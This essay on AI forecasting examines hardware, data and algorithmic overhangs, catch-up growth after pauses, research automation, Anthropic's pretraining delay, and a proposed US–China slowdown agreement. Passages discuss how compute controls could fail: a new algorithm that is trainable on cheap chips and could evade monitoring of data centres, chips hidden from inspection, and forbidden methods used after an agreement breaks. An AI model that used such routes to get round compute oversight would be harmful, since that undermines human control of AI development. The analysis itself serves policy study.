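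Heninger excluded one case that is more relevant to joint releases. The capacity of optical fibre grew through several generations of design, most of which needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once. It came later than the trend predicted, and capacity then grew unusually fast until it was back on trend. Heninger left this case out because he was interested in government bans, and the delay came from the technology itself. But it fits the last-ingredient model better than any of the ten large jumps do, and according to AI Impacts it produced no jump of more than ten years.

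One objection to Heninger's search is that few of the hundreds of graphs could test for catch-up growth, because most technologies have never faced an external pause that later ended completely while their inputs kept improving. Heninger didn't count how many had, and his conclusion is much weaker if the number is small. If there were only three such pauses and none led to catch-up growth, the true rate of catch-up could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. With 300 pauses, the limit would be 1%.

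Other candidates have been hard to check. After the US ended its ban on alcohol in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, but Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for production costs. Readers suggested another example, the treaties that limited warships between the world wars, after which the US Navy grew enormously. Heninger found the tonnage data too unreliable to use, and World War II would also explain the growth without any overhang.

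Heninger's sample is small, but his reasons for doubting catch-up are useful. An input keeps improving during a pause only if somebody else is paying for it. Airlines and air forces paid to improve jet engines, and video gamers paid for improvements in the graphics chips that AlexNet used. AI is now one of the main markets for advanced chips, so stopping AI development would also slow the improvement of its hardware. Investors and skilled workers might move to other fields and be slow to return. These reasons apply to legal pauses, but much less to an input that sits idle because developers haven't yet found the right method or dataset.

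### What an unbiased test would need

A fair test requires fixing the list of inputs before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could choose 50 unsolved problems today, write down which inputs each one seems to need, and define when an input counts as available. For a dataset, that might be the day the public can download it, and for hardware, the day a training run of a given size costs less than $1 million. The same rules must apply to every input, or the age comparison will have the same problems as the 2016 one.

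They would then follow all 50 problems, including those where every input arrives and nothing happens. For each problem and year, they would record whether all the inputs were available and whether performance jumped by more than, say, three years' worth of earlier progress. If jumps occurred in 20% of the years soon after the last input arrived and in 4% of other years, that would be good evidence for convergence. Researchers can't calculate either percentage from histories that cover only successful combinations.

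A historical version would be quicker. Researchers could take the ingredient lists from old grant proposals, survey articles and government plans, written before the outcomes were known. The Fifth Generation plan would then count as one prediction among many. Failed proposals are harder to find than successful ones, so this version would still have some survivorship bias.

### Which historical claims survive

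Claims about how long a particular input waited, such as the two decades for the first 10,000 protein structures, are fairly safe if they specify which version of the input they mean. The dates don't depend on which other inputs a narrator includes.

Claims that an input was necessary also hold up despite hindsight and selection when somebody tried to do without it, as teams using older methods did in the ImageNet contest. Comparisons between closely related models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, hold up for the same reason. The ImageNet and protein contests are especially useful because their organizers chose the measure in advance and recorded the losing entries.

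The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI advances *typically* come from convergence, because nobody has counted the combinations that failed. It also doesn't support the claim that new datasets are the usual trigger. Either claim could still be true. The four AI cases show that inputs can be available for years before anyone combines them, and then work well together, but forecasters can't use these cases to estimate how often a complete set of inputs leads to a large jump.

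gw's account of OpenAI's loss curve has some protection from hindsight because Brockman's remark came before the curve, but gw still chose stored research and compute as the ingredients afterwards. The loss in 2027 will be a fairer test, since the rival explanations are already on record.

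## Unused inputs that could be released together in future

Forecasters can avoid some of the errors of hindsight by naming unused inputs before anyone combines them. Because it is easy to list every resource that AI developers might use one day, they should ask five questions about each candidate. Has anyone measured how much of it is unused? Will it keep its value for a few years? What else does it need? Is someone already using it? What event would release it? The table gives rough answers for nine candidates.

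| Candidate | Slack measured? | Does it keep? | What it needs | Already in use? | What would release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that serve users | Roughly | Yes, and they earn money meanwhile | More text, or ways to reuse it | Yes, for other work | A company's decision |
| Chips that build up under a cap on training runs | No | While users keep paying for chips | Methods that suit larger runs | Partly | The end of the cap |
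| Methods of Chinese labs that are short of chips | Partly | Until better methods replace them | Chips | Yes, on smaller runs | Looser export controls or better Chinese chips |
| Methods that AI finds | No | Yes, and some gain value | Experiments and a large run | Soon after discovery | The next large run |
| A new learning paradigm | No | Yes | Possibly very little | No | A discovery |
| Private records | No | Mostly | Permission and capable models | By some owners | Contracts or new privacy laws |
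| Video | Partly | Yes | Much more compute | Partly | Cheaper compute |
| Robot experience | No | Until robot designs change | Many robots | By robot makers | Larger fleets |
| Training environments | No | Poorly | Strong base models | Yes | AI that can build them |

### Chips that now do other work

Companies rarely leave advanced chips switched off, so most of the compute that could be released is being used for something else. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that a company's total compute will grow more slowly as data centres take longer to build. But for another one or two years, companies could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute by giving training a larger share of their chips.

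Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If a company's total compute grows at that rate, training's share must nearly double every year. A company that starts with a fifth of its chips on training would reach 100% in about two and a half years and could not raise the share further.

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than compute did, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. If demand had stayed constant, companies could have moved about 44% of the chips that run agents to training. Demand has presumably grown, so the share they could move is smaller.

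A company loses revenue when it moves these chips, so it would do so only for a run that it expected to be unusually valuable. A batch of good new methods could lead it to expect that, and the chips and the methods would then be released together.

A legal cap on training runs could let much more compute build up. Heninger doubted catch-up growth mainly because an input stops improving when nobody pays for it, but under a cap that left other uses of compute alone, users would keep paying for new chips. The number of chips one run can use is also limited, because training a network involves steps that must happen in order, and their delays add up. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that this would limit runs to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP on current hardware. The lower figure is about 6,000 times the largest pretraining run that Mohri and colleagues knew of, so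 the limit would matter only after a very long build-up.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have good methods but too few chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that lead is a factor of 3.5 to 12 in effective compute, and ten times as many chips would roughly close it. The extra chips would greatly improve the Chinese companies' models but hardly improve on the best system in the world, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers can already use them.

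### Methods that AI might find in bulk

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki forecasts that AI may soon do for training methods what it has done for mathematics. He writes that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" in pretraining as soon as 2027 (quoted in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). This is a weak forecast, since he says only that it could conceivably happen, and he doesn't estimate how large the gains would be.

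He reasons from thresholds in pretraining loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the rate OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, it would take five or six months to get from 0.76 to that range. But one threshold in mathematics is weak evidence for where a threshold in a different field will be.

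The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a fuller argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), where he expects the abilities behind recent AI successes in mathematics to be worth even more in AI research. Those successes came largely from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. Mathematicians also want new concepts, which Toby Ord says AI systems have shown very little sign of producing. AI companies mainly want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anybody understands why they work.

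He also suggests that such methods could already be found. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because several of them had already seen that attention made training easier to run in parallel. If good combinations often go unused for years, a persistent search could find many at once. But Douglas made this judgment already knowing about the Transformer, and people overestimate how obvious a discovery was once they know it.

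Results are harder to check in AI research than in formal mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, but a training method has to be tested in experiments, and a method that works in small runs can fail in large ones. Khatri and colleagues found several such cases in reinforcement learning.

Companies have measured how much research AI does, but not how many methods remain to be found. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining.

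### A new paradigm on existing chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much larger hardware overhang. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never be able to found and run a large company unaided, and that someone will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that can. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that together run one fairly uniform learning algorithm. He argues that its design can't be very complicated because the genome is small, yet humans used the same kind of brain to invent farming, computers and rockets.

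Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. A card that performs 10^14 operations a second completes about 3 × 10^21 in a year. The largest pretraining run known to Mohri and colleagues used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be enough to train more than 150,000 such systems if each needed a year on one card.

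A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put a human lifetime of thinking at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times higher. Even that much compute cost only about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. Byrnes also expects a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 detailed papers about the brain, which would become useful once somebody understood the brain's algorithm in outline. In that case, a single discovery would be the only missing input, because cheap chips and the published findings are already available.

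Byrnes guesses that it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from an AI system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. Tens of thousands of people could then train one, so governments could not control it by watching the big data centres.

One objection is that somebody would have found the algorithm already, because so much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies are rarely discovered so late, and mentions wheeled suitcases as one of the exceptions. Commenters also point out that several newer network designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Others reply that these designs might share a limit because they share a basic approach.

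Byrnes also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might have been elegant even though nobody had found it despite a million-dollar prize. Huxiu reports that Anthropic mathematicians and Claude have since proved the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, so the length is little evidence of whether the proof is elegant. But the episode counts against his expectation that language models will be only a helpful tool in finding the new paradigm.

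The formulas for joint gains don't help here, because the compute-equivalent gain is infinite if language models can't reach the result with any amount of compute. The forecast depends almost entirely on whether the algorithm exists and how soon somebody finds it, and nobody can measure either today.

### Data that developers don't yet train on

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing. Epoch AI considers the data for such runs hard to find, but expects synthetic data and multimodal data, such as images and video, to be enough. By the corrected Chinchilla law, 1,000 times the compute calls for about 29 times as much text. Without that text, the extra compute is worth only a factor of 36, so a full substitute for it would be worth a further factor of 28. This estimate is generous because it treats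 video as equivalent to text, and an hour of traffic footage probably teaches a model little about law or chemistry.

Private records, such as an engineering firm's test results, are harder to value. The size of an archive is a poor guide to its value, because a billion card payments may contain less new information for a model than a few thousand failed experiments. Owners would normally release records one contract at a time, so a sudden jump is unlikely, but a change in privacy law could open many archives at once.

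Data on robot experience mostly has to be created. Ten thousand robots that each work 2,000 hours a year record 20 million hours a year, and only more robots or simulation can produce data faster. Companies collect this data because they want to train on it, so little of it builds up unused.

Training environments are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks that a computer can score, and developers use them for reinforcement learning. They lose value quickly because a new model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so developers have little reason to store them. But a model that is good at programming might build thousands of them in a few weeks, while AI is also finding new methods.

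### Research automation as a common cause

AI that can do research could release several inputs at once by finding methods, building training environments, writing synthetic text and getting more useful work out of existing chips. Some of this has already begun. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data.

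In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI adds to total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. Progress keeps accelerating if each round brings a larger improvement than the last, even with a fixed amount of compute, but the acceleration fades if the improvements get smaller.

METR's study of Anthropic made Davidson more confident in all three steps. Research labour, adjusted for quality, grew a great deal while capability scores rose by about as much as they normally would in two years, so a given rise in capability adds more labour than he had thought. Total progress roughly doubled although training compute didn't grow faster, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. Some of the acceleration had other causes, which he takes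 as a sign that a given amount of effort now produces more progress. He still thinks it "could go either way".

The main reply is that compute will limit the process. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and many methods may work only on runs larger than any yet tried. Davidson accepts that compute could cap the acceleration at several times today's pace, and the Anthropic evidence doesn't test this. METR saw no sign that a serious bottleneck would arise in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the case for labour alone is weaker still.

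In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model progress in methods as dependent on investment in compute, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. They fitted the model to steady growth in compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, and concluded that compute and time horizons must rise in proportion. Anthropic's doubled pace without faster growth in training compute is difficult to reconcile with strict proportionality, but easier to reconcile with a weaker version in which compute limits progress after a delay.

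Even rapid automation wouldn't release every input together. AI can find methods and write training environments within weeks, but new chip factories and fleets of robots take years. The physical inputs would limit the gains from the others. A lack of new text would also limit the gains from some methods. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, new methods that had the same effect as a larger model would match at most a 61-fold increase in training compute at Chinchilla's scale.

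Automation would also leave unused inputs little time to accumulate, as in the model of induced innovation. Progress would mostly look like fast growth, with jumps only where something delays the use of new methods. In pretraining, that delay is the wait for the next large run.

### AI-found methods and chips taken from other work

Suppose a developer starts a large pretraining run every six months. For the next run, it triples the compute, partly by using chips that had served users. Methods normally improve threefold a year, but AI makes the search for better methods four times as fast. The six months between runs then produce two years' worth of improvement, a factor of 3² = 9. If there is enough text to train on and the gains multiply, effective compute rises by a factor of 3 × 9 = 27.

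At twelvefold a year, that equals 16 months of growth. Six months of growth would have happened anyway, so the developer ends up 10 months ahead of the trend. The table varies one assumption at a time. Its third row applies the corrected Chinchilla law at Chinchilla's scale.

| Assumptions | Joint gain | Equivalent growth | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 27× | 16 months | 10 months |
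| The methods gain value with compute as the Transformer did over the LSTM | 41× | 18 months | 12 months |
| No new text, and the methods act like extra compute for a larger model | 12× | 12 months | 6 months |
| The run takes chips from experiments, so AI only doubles the speed of the search | 9× | 11 months | 5 months |
| AI makes the search ten times as fast | 729× | 32 months | 26 months |

The speed of the search matters far more than any interaction between compute and methods. By Cotra's reasoning, if labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers must become 16 times as productive with the same chips to search four times as fast. That is somewhat more than the factor of 12 that Anthropic staff informally estimate. To search ten times as fast, they would have to become 100 times as productive.

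The fourth row is a problem for the whole scenario. If AI finds many methods, chips for experiments become more valuable, so a developer has less reason to divert them to one enormous training run. To do that run, it would have to take more chips from its customers.

The 27-fold gain corresponds to about 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the 16 points that OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The estimate leaves out post-training, where AI-built environments could add more.

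### A pause that ends

Suppose a law bans training runs larger than today's for two years, but companies may still serve users and do research with smaller runs. Without the ban, training compute would have grown fourfold a year and methods would have improved threefold a year, for a 144-fold gain over the two years. Under the ban, companies keep buying chips to serve their users, but more slowly, and the compute available for a run only doubles each year. When the ban ends, developers can immediately use four times as much compute as before.

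Research on small runs would find fewer methods. Forethought calculates from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that, if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP between 2017 and 2025, better methods would have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of only 155. On the growing runs that developers actually used, the factor was 21,400. The compute needed would have halved every 13 months at the constant size, instead of about every seven. Over two years, the slower rate would cut it by a factor of 3.6.

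Compute and methods together give a jump of about 14-fold, if developers also find twice as much text. That equals 13 months of ordinary growth, so the ban leaves developers 11 months behind where they would have been. They would catch up fully only if compute and methods both kept growing as if there were no ban. If companies stopped buying chips and researchers left the field, there would be no jump and developers would lose the full two years.

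The factor of 3.6 may be too high. Most of the progress that Forethought calculates at constant compute came from the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't make again. If small runs yielded only a factor of 1.5, the jump would be sixfold, or about nine months of growth. Methods whose advantage grows with compute could instead make the jump larger, about 25-fold if they resembled the Transformer.

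Anthropic has provided a small real example. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

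Growth of twelvefold a year comes to a factor of 1.33 over six weeks. If chips and methods kept accumulating at the normal rate, the delayed model could be better by that factor than one trained on time, a gain of less than two points on Epoch's index. According to the AI Futures Project's model, almost all the lost time would be made up. Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, because research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

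The estimate comes from a model of future progress, so nobody has yet observed the recovery. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for post-training. If so, hardly any compute would have sat idle, and the delay would be a poor test of what happens when unused compute is released. Another reader took from the essay that Anthropic had moved many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would mean fewer new methods for the delayed run.

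Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. He proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Even the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay if every new model has to go through it. Lifland estimates that a 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

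When one training run starts late, researchers keep developing methods for it with their best AI. A waiting period instead withholds that AI from them, so they have fewer methods to release later. The reduction is small because the model they already have is only slightly worse.

### More compute, fewer new methods

*AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, sets out Plan A, in which the US and China agree to slow AI development. In their summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox stress that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction. Under the plan, each country inspects the other's data centres, and the US could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in sites it can audit (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*). Training runs keep growing, while the agreement holds back progress in methods.

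Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that Plan A builds up two overhangs that could be released if the agreement fails. The first is in compute, because methods more or less stop improving in about 2030 but total compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The second is in methods. Companies may look for new methods as long as they publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who breaks the agreement could then use the forbidden ones.

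This algorithmic overhang does well on the five questions. People would know what was in it, it would stay usable for years, and the growing training runs could make it more valuable. By contrast, developers would already be training on the compute, so its direct effect on capability would have arrived gradually.

Suppose the agreement fails in 2033, after three years in which researchers found methods at half the usual rate, measured in orders of magnitude, and the international body forbade all of them. Together, these methods are worth a factor of 5.2 on training runs of the 2030 size. If the gain is the same at every scale, the jump when the agreement fails is also 5.2-fold. If the gain grows with compute as the fitted laws for mixture-of-experts models imply, the jump is seven- or eightfold. If it grows as steeply as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the jump is about 31-fold.

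If growth is twelvefold a year, these jumps equal between 8 and 17 months of growth. They would seem larger to people in 2033 who were used to slower progress. If only compute were growing, by a hundredfold in three years, a 5.2-fold jump would equal about one year of growth and a 31-fold jump more than two years.

Forethought worries more about what would happen after the jump. If AI systems do the research, extra chips provide both more researchers and more experiments, so a larger stock of compute speeds up later progress. Forethought uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). These figures apply one estimated ratio across a 10,000-fold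 increase in compute. They also assume that nothing else becomes the bottleneck, although an experiment that takes a week of computing can't finish in a day just because there are more chips.

The compute also matters if the agreement holds but someone cheats. If China hid 1.5% of its chips throughout, a hundredfold increase in its stock would make the hidden part 1.5 times as large as its entire 2030 stock. With the published methods, a project using the hidden chips could outperform anything China had in 2030, though it would still be far smaller than the legal runs of 2033.

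Plan A has less control over research on small machines, which is where Byrnes expects the new paradigm to come from. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than the largest runs are rare. It accepts that they would be more worrying if the plan greatly increased the inputs to such discoveries. Cheaper chips and open research would increase those inputs to some extent, but a company that has to publish whatever it finds would also have less reason to look.
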